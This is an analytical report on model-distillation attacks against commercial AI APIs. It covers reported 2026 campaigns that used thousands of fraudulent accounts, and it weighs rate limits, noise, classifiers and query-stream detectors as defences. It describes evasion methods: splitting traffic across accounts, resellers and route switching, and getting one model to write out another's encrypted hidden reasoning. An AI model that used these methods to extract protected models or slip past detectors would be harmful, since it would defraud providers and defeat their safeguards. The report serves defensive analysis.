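Token probabilities are an exception, since they add information without adding tokens to the answer. Suppose the teacher gives options A, B, C and D probabilities of 70%, 25%, 4% and 1%. A student that sees only "A" can't tell that B was a serious candidate and D was not. With the whole distribution $q$, the attacker can train the student's own probabilities $p$ to match it by minimising

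$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k,$$

where $k$ runs over the options. If the attacker sees only a label, just one term of this sum remains. He could estimate the 70% by sampling the same question repeatedly, but would need about 84 answers for a standard error of five percentage points.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 900 queries to copy the linear classifier in the active-learning experiments from its labels. Solving equations in the exact scores, as Tramèr and colleagues had done, would take about 64 queries, one per weight.

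Returning fewer probabilities may not protect a model much. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier with 1,000 categories, using about 130,000 queries. A student model trained on all 1,000 probabilities had the correct category among its top five guesses 84.8% of the time, while one trained on only the five highest probabilities scored 85.0%. The other 995 probabilities evidently added almost nothing, so a provider that wants to reduce what an attacker learns from each query has to return well under five, or none.

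Providers gained another reason to restrict probabilities when Carlini and colleagues used them to recover part of a production model itself. Restricting probabilities also makes it harder for honest customers to judge how far to trust an answer.

Reasoning traces are the other rich source of information, and summarising them has a similar effect. If a provider replaces an 8,000-token trace with a 500-token summary, the attacker gets a sixteenth of the text. If the hidden tokens still count towards the customer's limit, each token of reasoning the attacker receives uses up 16 times as much of that limit. The protection is incomplete because some attackers extract the hidden reasoning, and Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make up for much of its absence.

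### Adding noise to the scores

Caliber, the defence by Wang and colleagues that adds noise to returned scores, is a compromise between publishing probabilities and withholding them. The provider chooses how much accuracy a suspicious account should keep. The same amount of noise can ruin one model's answers and barely affect another's, so Caliber measures it relative to the typical gap $S$ between a model's highest and second-highest scores:

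$$v = \frac{\sigma^2}{S^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. A curve fitted to test questions then gives the $v$ needed for the chosen accuracy. Across eight language models, the result missed the target by 1.4% on average.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the damage carries over to students. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the attacker collected its scores for the options in 12,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The table gives percentage accuracy on other MMLU questions. In the last three columns, the teacher's scores contained enough noise to reduce its accuracy to 95%, 85% or 75% of normal.

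| Model | Before distillation | No noise | 95% kept | 85% kept | 75% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 7B | n/a | 72.0 | 68.2 | 61.2 | 53.1 |
| Student, 0.5B | 44.1 | 51.1 | 48.9 | 48.3 | 46.4 |
| Student, 1.5B | 59.0 | 62.1 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 58.6 |
| Student, 3B | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 65.7 | 62.9 |

At the strongest setting, the two larger students ended up slightly worse than before the attack, and the smallest kept a third of its gain. But a wrongly suspected customer would get a model that answers 53.1% of questions correctly instead of 72.0%. The mildest setting reduces accuracy much less for such a customer, but it had almost no effect on the two larger students. Even without noise, the students gained only three to seven points, so small differences between the columns may be due to chance.

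A separate experiment on images measured how much an attacker gains by averaging repeated replies. The student scored 50.0% with one noisy reply per image. With 16 replies it scored 60.4%, practically the same as without the defence. When the provider fixed the noise for each image, 16 repetitions gave only 50.3%. The attacker could still average the replies to slightly altered versions of each image, since each version would receive its own noise.

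This kind of noise makes a rate limit more effective because it raises the $Q$ a given student needs. But it gives little protection when an attacker can ask for written answers instead of scores. Wang and colleagues leave free text for future work and warn that errors may compound if a provider adds noise to every token.

### The teacher as a grader

The teacher can also judge text that the student writes, instead of writing the training text itself. The student, running on the attacker's machine, writes two answers to a question. The teacher picks the better one, and the attacker uses that choice as a reward in reinforcement learning. The teacher's reply can be a single token, "A" or "B".

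This largely gets round a limit on output tokens. Consider 100,000 gradings in which the attacker sends the teacher one 8,000-token attempt each time and receives a one-token mark. At Opus 5.5 prices, the input costs $3,200, compared with $16,000 for having the teacher write the same amount of text. The output comes to 100,000 tokens, which the Start tier allows in 15 seconds. The limits on requests and input tokens matter far more. With an allowance of 2 million input tokens a minute, the job takes nearly seven hours. (A teacher that reasons at length before giving a mark produces more output, which narrows the difference.)

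A provider that limits only output tokens would therefore miss this form of distillation. However, the attacker learns very little from each query, since a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. Reinforcement learning also needs many attempts. At 16 attempts per question, as in DeepSeek's method, 10,000 questions would produce 160,000 answers to mark.

The attacker can reduce this by training a grader of his own, usually called a reward model. It gives each answer a number $r$, and training adjusts it so that

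$$\Pr[\text{teacher prefers A to B}] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

matches the verdicts already collected. After that, the attacker can mark any number of attempts without querying the teacher. The copy will be imperfect, and a student trained against it for long enough tends to find answers that score well for bad reasons, so the attacker may have to return to the teacher for fresh verdicts.

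For mathematics and programming, an attacker often does not need the teacher model to grade answers, because fixed rules or software tests can check them. The teacher's grades are more valuable for work such as legal drafting or customer support, where no simple check exists.

### Public outputs and open teachers

A rate limit doesn't stop an attacker from training on outputs that other people have already published, such as the ShareGPT conversations used to train Vicuna. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public dataset, contains a million real conversations with language models. Liu and colleagues used only the users' messages for their benchmark, but an attacker could also train on the models' replies.

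An attacker can train on conversations that a model's users have posted publicly, without sending the provider any queries. The provider can't prevent this by limiting each customer's queries, because a large collection can come from many people who each use the service normally. If 10,000 people each post ten conversations, the collection contains 100,000, and any number of attackers can copy it.

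Published outputs have drawbacks. They come from whatever models were available when people collected them, and usually contain only text. The attacker also can't choose the prompts, so they can use the active-learning methods above to select from the collection, but not to choose new queries for the teacher.

An open-weight teacher removes most of these drawbacks. The attacker runs it on rented or owned machines, pays for computing time, and has no account to lose. The $P$ is as generous as possible, since the attacker can read every token probability and the full reasoning trace. The attacker can also have the teacher score each token of the student's own attempts, which gives much more detailed feedback than a single mark. The results can be very good, as with the OpenThoughts students of QwQ-32B, whose 1.2 million training examples are also public.

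An open teacher can't supply abilities that only closed models have. According to an estimate in Hindustan Times, Chinese models, many of which have open weights, are three to six months behind. This gives a rough idea of how long the closed models' advantage lasts, though Lambert's comments suggest that it is larger for agentic work than for mathematics.

The gap also limits how long a delay is useful. If open models catch up within six months, an attacker who needs 800 days to collect the 100,000 traces of the earlier example with one account would do better to wait for those models. With five accounts, however, the attacker can collect the traces in 160 days, within the six months. If the gap is three months, the attacker needs nine accounts to finish in time.

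An attacker can also combine an open teacher with a closed one. If an open model can already answer 80% of those 100,000 prompts well, and the attacker can check which ones, only 20,000 need to go to the closed teacher. A single account can then collect the traces in 160 days instead of 800. Those 20,000 are also the prompts on which the closed model most outperforms the open one, so the attacker still gets the provider's most valuable data with a fifth of the traffic.

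## What happened when real distillation campaigns met providers' limits?

The distillers whom American AI companies exposed in 2026 sent millions of queries, spread over thousands of accounts. Nearly everything known about these campaigns comes from the companies that sell the teacher models. These companies compete with the laboratories they accuse and have published little of their evidence, so their figures need careful reading.

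### Sixteen million exchanges

The first disclosures came in mid-February. Google reported a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In the OpenThoughts experiments, 100,000 examples were enough to make a small model good at mathematics. But Anthropic lets a Start customer queue that many prompts in a single batch, so the campaign's size alone doesn't suggest that limits hindered it.

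In the same week, OpenAI sent American lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its models and of using "obfuscated methods" to get past its defences, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security reports that, according to OpenAI, DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

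| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use |

Anthropic says it is highly confident in these attributions. It based them on IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched the timing of the MiniMax campaign to the company's public product plans. But it did not publish the addresses or metadata, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

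Rate limits are only one possible reason the three laboratories used so many accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the laboratories could not have opened one large account in their own names even without rate limits. They bought access from commercial resellers instead. Anthropic suspected that DeepSeek balanced its traffic across accounts to increase throughput, improve reliability and avoid detection. The throughput motive suggests that limits on single accounts did matter.

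One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. If each account could obtain 1 million tokens a day, as assumed earlier for a new account, 20,000 accounts could obtain 20 billion a day. They would collect the earlier example's 800 million tokens in about an hour.

Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it, within hours according to Just Security. In the cost formula, such bans raise the attacker's spending but add hardly any time.

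Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A waiting period for new customers does not delay an attacker who already has thousands of accounts, so to slow the copying of a new model, a provider would have to restrict that model for existing customers too.

### What an average of 670 exchanges allows

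The 24,000 accounts made 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each. Anthropic did not publish how long the campaigns lasted, but over 100 days this would be fewer than seven a day. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert guessed, the average account handled 7 to 17 million tokens, which would cost at most about $340 at today's output price for Opus 5.5. The average account could therefore have done all its work in one month and stayed below the Start tier's $500 spending cap.

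To restrict this average account, a provider would have to cap it at fewer than 670 exchanges in total. A programmer using a coding agent might need that many within days, because the agent sends a new request at almost every step.

The average hides a wide spread, however. Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, each of them made more than 3,400 exchanges on average, about five times the overall figure. A cap could therefore remove much more traffic than the average suggests. If account $i$ would send $x_i$ requests without a cap, a cap of $c$ lets through

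$$\sum_i \min(x_i, c).$$

Suppose 2,400 of the 24,000 accounts sent 6,000 requests each and the rest sent 74 each, which again makes 16 million. A cap of 670 requests per account would let through only 3.2 million, 80% fewer.

But this assumes that the attacker doesn't react. An adaptive attacker would move requests from the busy accounts to the idle ones until all 24,000 sent about 670 each, and the full 16 million would get through without buying more accounts. Such an attacker would have to pay for more accounts only if the cap were below that average. A cap of 67 requests per account would have forced the campaigns to use about 240,000 accounts, but it would also have limited honest customers to 67 requests.

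A cap might hinder the attacker at somewhat more than 670 exchanges, for two reasons. Some accounts probably sent few requests because Anthropic banned them early, and the attacker could not have moved any traffic to those. Accounts in the mixed networks also carried other customers' requests, which would count towards the cap. Neither effect seems likely to raise the cap enough that businesses would not notice it.

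### Resellers, shared subscriptions and switching between routes

The US government took up the accusations over the following months. In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" in a memo quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In July, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official cited in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

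LawAI, a legal think tank, doubts that distillation amounts to stealing trade secrets, since anybody with an account can obtain ordinary outputs. It thinks the best argument to the contrary is that mass distillation takes unusual effort, such as coordinating proxy accounts, and that this effort lets a distiller learn more than an ordinary customer could. A rate limit may therefore have some legal value even when it fails to stop anyone, because it forces the attacker to make that effort.

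In early September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three laboratories that Anthropic had named of together extracting billions of tokens from American models.

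The agencies describe several ways these companies obtain more queries. Resellers known as "transfer stations" get them past regional restrictions and make the traffic harder to trace. The companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, so several people use up an allowance the provider priced for one. When a provider blocks one route, software automatically switches to another, such as a cloud platform or an aggregator that sells access to many models.

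Switching between routes weakens any limit that applies to only one of them. If an attacker draws equally on four routes to the same model, halving the limit on one reduces the total number of queries by at most an eighth, and the attacker can avoid even that loss if the other three have spare capacity.

The agencies treat heavy use as a warning sign, but lower limits are not among the three actions they want companies to take immediately. They suggest watching for subscriptions with unusually high usage, new accounts that go straight to their maximum, and throughput on the scale of a large business. They also advise companies that suspect distillation to alter their responses subtly, although they report that distillers already run quality checks to detect such measures.

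The advisory is less reliable on dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and only three of the twelve at most existed early enough to help train the original R1: GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model listed as "GPT-4 Mini". Among the others, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between May and September, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

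The agencies may have meant the later versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after the period the agencies give. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, which rate limits could not protect.

These mistakes are a good reason not to use the advisory as evidence of what went into any particular model. They do not refute its description of the methods, which agrees with Anthropic's. That agreement is only weak confirmation, because the agencies may have relied on what the companies told them.

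China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September as groundless and without legal basis. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including in the United States, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state newspaper Global Times). The ministry is right about the technique, but it does not address Anthropic's complaint, which is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service.

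### Two requests per account per day

The campaigns disclosed later in September used each account even more lightly. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day. If the report is right, Moonshot's own users supplied the prompts, so Moonshot did not need to write any for this traffic. Real users' questions are also harder to distinguish from ordinary traffic than prompts written for distillation.

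On 30 September OpenAI described a campaign against its models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. It began on 1 July at low volume. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw more than 4,000 users send 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern. It then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it says it had fully disrupted by 28 July.

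| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories on Claude | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 | period not published |
| Moonshot's part of these | over 3.4 million | "hundreds" | over 3,400 | period not published |
| Moonshot's relay to Claude | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 | about 6 |
| Extraction from OpenAI's models, 24–25 July | 16,000 | over 4,000 | about 4 | about 2 |

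No provider could set a limit low enough to stop two requests a day. The OpenAI figures cover only the requests that matched the pattern, so the same users may have sent many others, but nothing suggests that those users were close to any limit.

With so few requests, the operators needed each one to be valuable, and they were after hidden reasoning. A provider that hides its model's reasoning may still send it, encrypted, to the customer's program, which can return it with the next request so that the provider doesn't have to store it. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI says that one of the operators' methods was to take encrypted reasoning from one conversation and ask a model in another to write it out. They did not break the encryption or get into a database, according to the company. Anthropic accused Moonshot of using a similar method with Claude.

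Independent researchers had found related weaknesses when they tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. According to Tom's Hardware, their August 2026 paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, describes giving a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out as plain text. After they reported this to the providers, they could no longer carry out the same attacks. This is the best independent evidence on any of the campaigns, but it confirms only that the method worked, not who used it. It also weakens LawAI's doubts about trade secrets, since LawAI said the legal case would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning.

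OpenAI closed the pathway and strengthened the barriers between users, organisations and model families. It also banned or restricted the fraudulent accounts and tightened its sign-up controls.

OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but does not know whether all the operators belonged together. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the company offered no technical evidence for the attribution and said it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI also did not publish how many attempts succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was produced by distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot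 had distilled OpenAI's models.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic claims in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that new methods have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%, though it calls the evidence early.

Most of the changes concern the interface profile $P$. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* lists several restrictions on moving reasoning around. API accounts opened since 31 August cannot edit certain parts of an earlier conversation when using Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older Claude models, which have weaker protections, can no longer read reasoning that newer ones produced. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the resulting reasoning. This last rule makes account splitting less useful, because an attacker can no longer collect encrypted reasoning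 through one organisation's account and have it written out through another's.

The second change is a two-stage classifier, a pair of models trained to recognise requests that try, directly or indirectly, to draw out the full reasoning. In such designs, a first check that takes little compute usually screens every request, and a more careful one examines those it flags. Anthropic says that internal and external teams attacked the filters and that it then fixed the weaknesses they found. It considers the system about as robust as the one that prevents Claude from helping to build biological weapons, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

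Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%. A business that sends a million requests a month could still have up to 1,000 of them wrongly blocked. Because honest requests vastly outnumber extraction attempts, many of the blocked requests can be honest even at this low rate. If one request in a thousand is an extraction attempt and the classifier stops 90% of these, then out of a million requests it would block 900 attempts and up to 999 honest requests.

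Only the third group of measures resembles query-rate limiting. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes how Anthropic restricts persistent abusers through account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. The caps apply only to accounts Anthropic already suspects, so they depend on detection and don't change ordinary customers' limits. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after a campaign began.

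On 24 September, Anthropic began billing for some requests that its safeguards block, even if the model has produced no answer. According to KultureGeek, it does this only where it believes the filter is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The aim is to make repeated attempts expensive, but Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that innocent customers can end up paying too. Several developers also had to rewrite their software to fit the new restrictions.

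Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At Opus 5.5 prices, each trillion would have brought in between $4 million (all input) and $20 million (all output). Anthropic presumably believes that most of this traffic came from distillers, since it gave up the revenue, but it has no obvious way to be sure.

### Where the fall of 90 to 99% came from

Anthropic says that, by its own count, distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens from its platform. KultureGeek notes that no independent auditor has checked this. The count includes only extraction that Anthropic recognises, so it could fall without a real decline if some attackers switched to a method the company has not yet noticed. Using an unusually busy summer month as the baseline would exaggerate the improvement. Some distillers may also have moved to other providers instead of stopping.

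A fall of 90% is also very different from a fall of 99%. By September, Anthropic had reported 180 million messages in five months, or about 36 million a month. If reasoning fell in proportion and every message had carried a trace, a 90% fall would leave 3.6 million traces a month and a 99% fall would leave 360,000. Many messages surely carried none, so the real numbers are lower. But even 360,000 a month would add up in under three months to the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used for its distilled models.

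To see what part rate limits may have played, it helps to write the harvest $H$ of reasoning tokens as a product,

$$H = K\,u\,s\,l,$$

where $K$ is the number of accounts, $u$ the requests that each sends, $s$ the share of requests that succeed in extracting reasoning, and $l$ the average number of reasoning tokens in a success. Bans reduce $K$, and also $u$ if they come early. The isolation of reasoning and the classifier reduce $s$. A usage cap reduces only $u$. A tenfold fall in any one factor, or smaller falls in several, would produce the 90%.

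Anthropic has not published a breakdown, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from usage caps. The caps probably contributed little. For caps alone to produce even the lower figure, they would have had to cut the accounts in the Moonshot relay from about 56 requests in ten days to fewer than six. Caps on suspected accounts could do that, but the fall would then be due mostly to detection.

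### OpenAI's test in November

OpenAI has since published figures for $s$ alone. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI released on 20 November, reports an internal test in which automated attackers adapted their strategy to the defence. When the attackers tried to recover reasoning that the model had produced for an earlier request, they succeeded in 54.0% of cases against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning produced in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

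The new safeguards resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI trained the model to refuse extraction requests and added classifiers that check both requests and answers. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* explains that OpenAI also ties the hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it, so if someone edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed. The rates combine results from six attacking models. This is a harder test than one with a naive attacker, but OpenAI built both the attack and the defence, and well-funded people with several months to try may find methods that the six models did not.

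These are roughly 270-fold and 25-fold falls. Either is large enough to explain a drop of at least 90% in harvested reasoning without any change in rate limits. OpenAI's results do not show what happened at Anthropic, but they make the isolation and the classifiers the most likely explanation.

They also suggest how query limits could become useful again. If attempts succeed independently with probability $s$, an attacker needs $1/s$ attempts per trace on average, which is about two at the old success rate of 54.0% and 500 at the new rate of 0.2%. Suppose an attacker with the 5,380 accounts of the Moonshot relay wants 100,000 traces within eight days. Each account has to send about four requests a day at the old rate and about 1,160 at the new one. A limit of a few hundred requests a day per account would slow this attacker down, and many individual customers would never reach it, though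 businesses would.

Charging for blocked requests would have a similar effect. If each failed attempt contains 8,000 tokens of input and costs the usual $4 per million, the 499 failures for every success cost about $16. At $20 per million, the teacher produced the trace itself for 16 cents. (This combines Anthropic's prices with OpenAI's success rate, so it is only an illustration.)

Studies disagree about how much distillers lose without a model's exact reasoning. OpenAI trained copies of the same student on different data. Some received only what customers normally see, which is final answers, reasoning summaries and the model's use of tools, while others also received the exact reasoning. The second group generally did better on cybersecurity tests, and kept an advantage after reinforcement learning when the students could spend more computation on each problem. Javaheri and colleagues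 found no such advantage in reasoning ability after reinforcement learning. Both results could be right for the skills tested. OpenAI has an interest in showing that what it protects is valuable. If Javaheri and colleagues are right more generally, a distiller that harvests 99% less reasoning loses much less than 99% of the benefit.

Distillers do not seem to have given up. OpenAI says it has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026, and the pace rose considerably over the summer. In a busy week, it may act against as many accounts as Anthropic counted in all three February campaigns. It is hard to judge whether OpenAI's enforcement is a success without an estimate of how many of the accounts it acted against belonged to honest customers.

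Smaller collections can avoid all of these defences. The Reuters review that The Straits Times published in November describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University whose researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They built 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query. A single account can send 5,000 ordinary questions without coming near a limit, and those questions contain no attempts to extract hidden reasoning that a classifier could detect.

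## Can a provider limit a group of accounts as if it were one?

The average account in the disclosed campaigns sent too few queries for a per-account limit to stop it. A provider could instead work out which accounts belong together and apply one limit to their combined queries. It could also try to make the extra accounts useless without having to find out who owns them.

### Detectors that read the query stream

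Early detectors looked for odd patterns in a single account's queries. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, was made for image classifiers. It measures the distance from each new query to the most similar earlier one. For ordinary pictures, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers of that period often altered earlier pictures in small, regular steps. This distorts the curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when the distortion is large enough. SEAT, from 2021, counts pairs of very similar queries and flags accounts that have too many.

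Neither method carries over well to text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested both on text queries using the methods' original decision rules. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest users and 15.0% of attackers.

Their own detector checks whether a batch of queries, taken together, resembles the provider's usual traffic:

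1. A small language model turns each query into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that queries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. The provider takes a window of incoming queries, 1,500 in the main tests, and an equally large sample of past honest queries.
3. It computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two batches.
4. It repeats this with 20 different honest samples and averages the results.
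5. It flags the window if the average is above a threshold. The provider sets the threshold by comparing pairs of honest batches, so that 95% of those comparisons fall below it.

If $x$ and $x'$ are queries from the incoming window and $y$ and $y'$ are past honest queries, the discrepancy is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{mean}\,k(x,x') + \text{mean}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\text{mean}\,k(x,y),$$

where $k$ is close to 1 for similar queries and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When both batches come from the same kind of traffic, queries are as similar across the batches as within them, and the result is about zero. The method needs no examples of attacks, which is useful because a provider may not have any.

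Liu and colleagues tested it on 14 combinations of attack and honest queries, and adapted older detectors to use the same windows. The table gives the percentage of windows that each detector flagged. The Mahalanobis method measures how far queries lie from the centre of the honest traffic.

| Detector | Honest windows | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
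| Mahalanobis | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

MMD is the best of these, but its false positive rate of 0.3% may not hold for individual accounts. The tests drew their honest windows at random from a pool of honest queries, and a real customer's queries are not a random sample of everybody's. A law firm asks mostly about law, so its window could differ from the provider's overall traffic as much as an attacker's does. The 0.3% rate is more plausible for a window that mixes queries from many customers.

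### Why splitting weakens the signal

Suppose that a share $\rho$ of the $n$ queries in a window comes from an attacker, and that $\Delta$ is the discrepancy for a window of attack queries only. The expected discrepancy of the mixed window is then $\rho^2 \Delta$. Random differences between honest windows shrink in proportion to $1/n$. How well the attack stands out therefore depends roughly on

$$n\,\rho^2\,\Delta.$$

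If the attacker's share halves, the provider needs a window four times as large to see the attack equally well.

The measurements fit this pattern. On five of the 14 combinations, when 5% of queries were the attacker's, MMD caught 1.2% of 100-query windows and 74.4% of 1,500-query windows. At 10%, it caught 4.8% and 93.6%. At 25% or more, it caught nearly all windows, even those of 100 queries.

An account that sends only unusual extraction queries is therefore easy to recognise after 100 of them. But an account sending two requests a day, as in the campaign OpenAI disclosed, takes 50 days to send 100, and OpenAI shut that campaign down within four weeks.

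Putting all customers in one window doesn't solve the problem. If attack queries make up 0.1% of a provider's traffic rather than 5%, their share is 50 times smaller, so the window has to be 50², or 2,500, times larger, which is 3.75 million queries. Over that many queries, a news event or the start of a school term could easily change the traffic more than the attack does.

The most useful window contains mainly requests from the attacker's accounts. The 4,000 users whom OpenAI noticed sent 16,000 requests in two days, enough to fill ten windows of 1,500 if OpenAI had already known that the users belonged together. The grouping can be approximate. If four out of five accounts in a group were honest and equally active, the attacker would still account for 20% of the requests, and MMD caught 93.7% of windows when the attacker's share was only 10%.

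### Queries that look natural

All this assumes that attack queries differ from honest ones. If $\Delta$ is close to zero, no window is large enough to tell them apart. In the tests, the attack queries were exam-style prompts, questions about medicine or text derived from Wikipedia, and the honest queries mostly came from other datasets.

That probably explains why, in Liu and colleagues' benchmark of six attacks, two detectors, MMD and SEAT, caught QEDKS's generated queries but almost entirely missed ordinary distillation with real users' prompts. The third detector, PRADA, flagged one of the 20 ordinary batches, none from QEDKS and one of the four honest ones. The batches held only 50 queries each, but that was enough for MMD and SEAT to catch QEDKS, so the small size alone doesn't explain the result.

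An attacker can also make unusual queries look more natural, but the resulting student model is less accurate. Liu and colleagues tested this on an attack that copies a classifier of film reviews, using two modified versions that chose queries closer to honest traffic. In windows with 5% attack queries, detection fell from 84% for the original attack to 70% and 78% for the modified versions, while the student's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.4% and 67.1%. Once attack queries reached 10% of the window, MMD caught every version. Nine points of accuracy is a lot to lose for such a small gain in secrecy, though Liu and colleagues say that stronger adaptive attackers are possible. An attacker who starts with real users' prompts, as Moonshot allegedly did when it relayed its customers' requests to Claude, doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy in this way.

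The detector also depends on a clean record of honest traffic, which a provider lacks if distillers have gone undiscovered among its customers for months. When 1% of the reference queries came from attackers, MMD's detection rate at a 5% attacker share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When 5% came from attackers, MMD flagged 62.7% of honest windows and only 0.3% of windows with a 5% attacker share, because the mixed windows now resembled the reference more closely than the honest ones did.

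### One false alarm in a thousand

Like a classifier for single requests, even a very accurate detector of accounts raises many false alarms when attackers are rare. If a share $\pi$ of accounts belongs to distillers, and the detector flags a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of honest accounts, then the proportion of flagged accounts that really belong to distillers is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

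Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 20,000 belong to distillers, about as many as in the reseller network that Anthropic described. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 9,980 honest accounts. If it also flagged 90% of the distillers' accounts, or 18,000, then 64% of the accounts it flagged would belong to distillers.

But splitting lowers $t$ and leaves $f$ unchanged. If the distillers send so few queries from each account that the detector finds only 1.2% of their accounts, as MMD did in the hardest case above, it flags 240 of them along with the same 9,980 honest ones. Only about 2% of the flagged accounts belong to distillers, and a provider that banned every flagged account would ban about 40 honest accounts for each distiller account.

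Repeated testing produces more false alarms. If the provider runs the test every week and the errors are independent, about 5% of honest accounts, or half a million, receive at least one false alarm in a year. The errors probably aren't independent, because a customer with unusual work sends unusual queries every week. Fewer customers would then receive false alarms, but they would receive them repeatedly.

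The provider can lower $f$ by raising the threshold, but then it misses more attackers. In a test by Liu and colleagues, a looser threshold raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6% and false positives from zero to 1.6% of honest windows. With 10 million accounts, 1.6% is about 160,000 people, so such an alarm is better used to choose accounts for closer inspection than to ban them.

### Linked accounts and pooled limits

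To find accounts that belong together, a provider can look for things they share, such as a payment card, network address, device or hour of creation. Their prompts can also link them, as in the campaign that OpenAI disclosed.

Once the provider has a group, it can apply a pooled limit. If account $i$ uses $x_i$ tokens a day, a per-account limit requires each $x_i$ to stay below $r$, while a pooled limit requires

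$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{group}} x_i \le r.$$

In the earlier example, 100 accounts, each allowed 1 million tokens a day, collected 800 million tokens in 8 days. If the provider links all 100 and makes them share one account's allowance, collecting the same amount takes 800 days.

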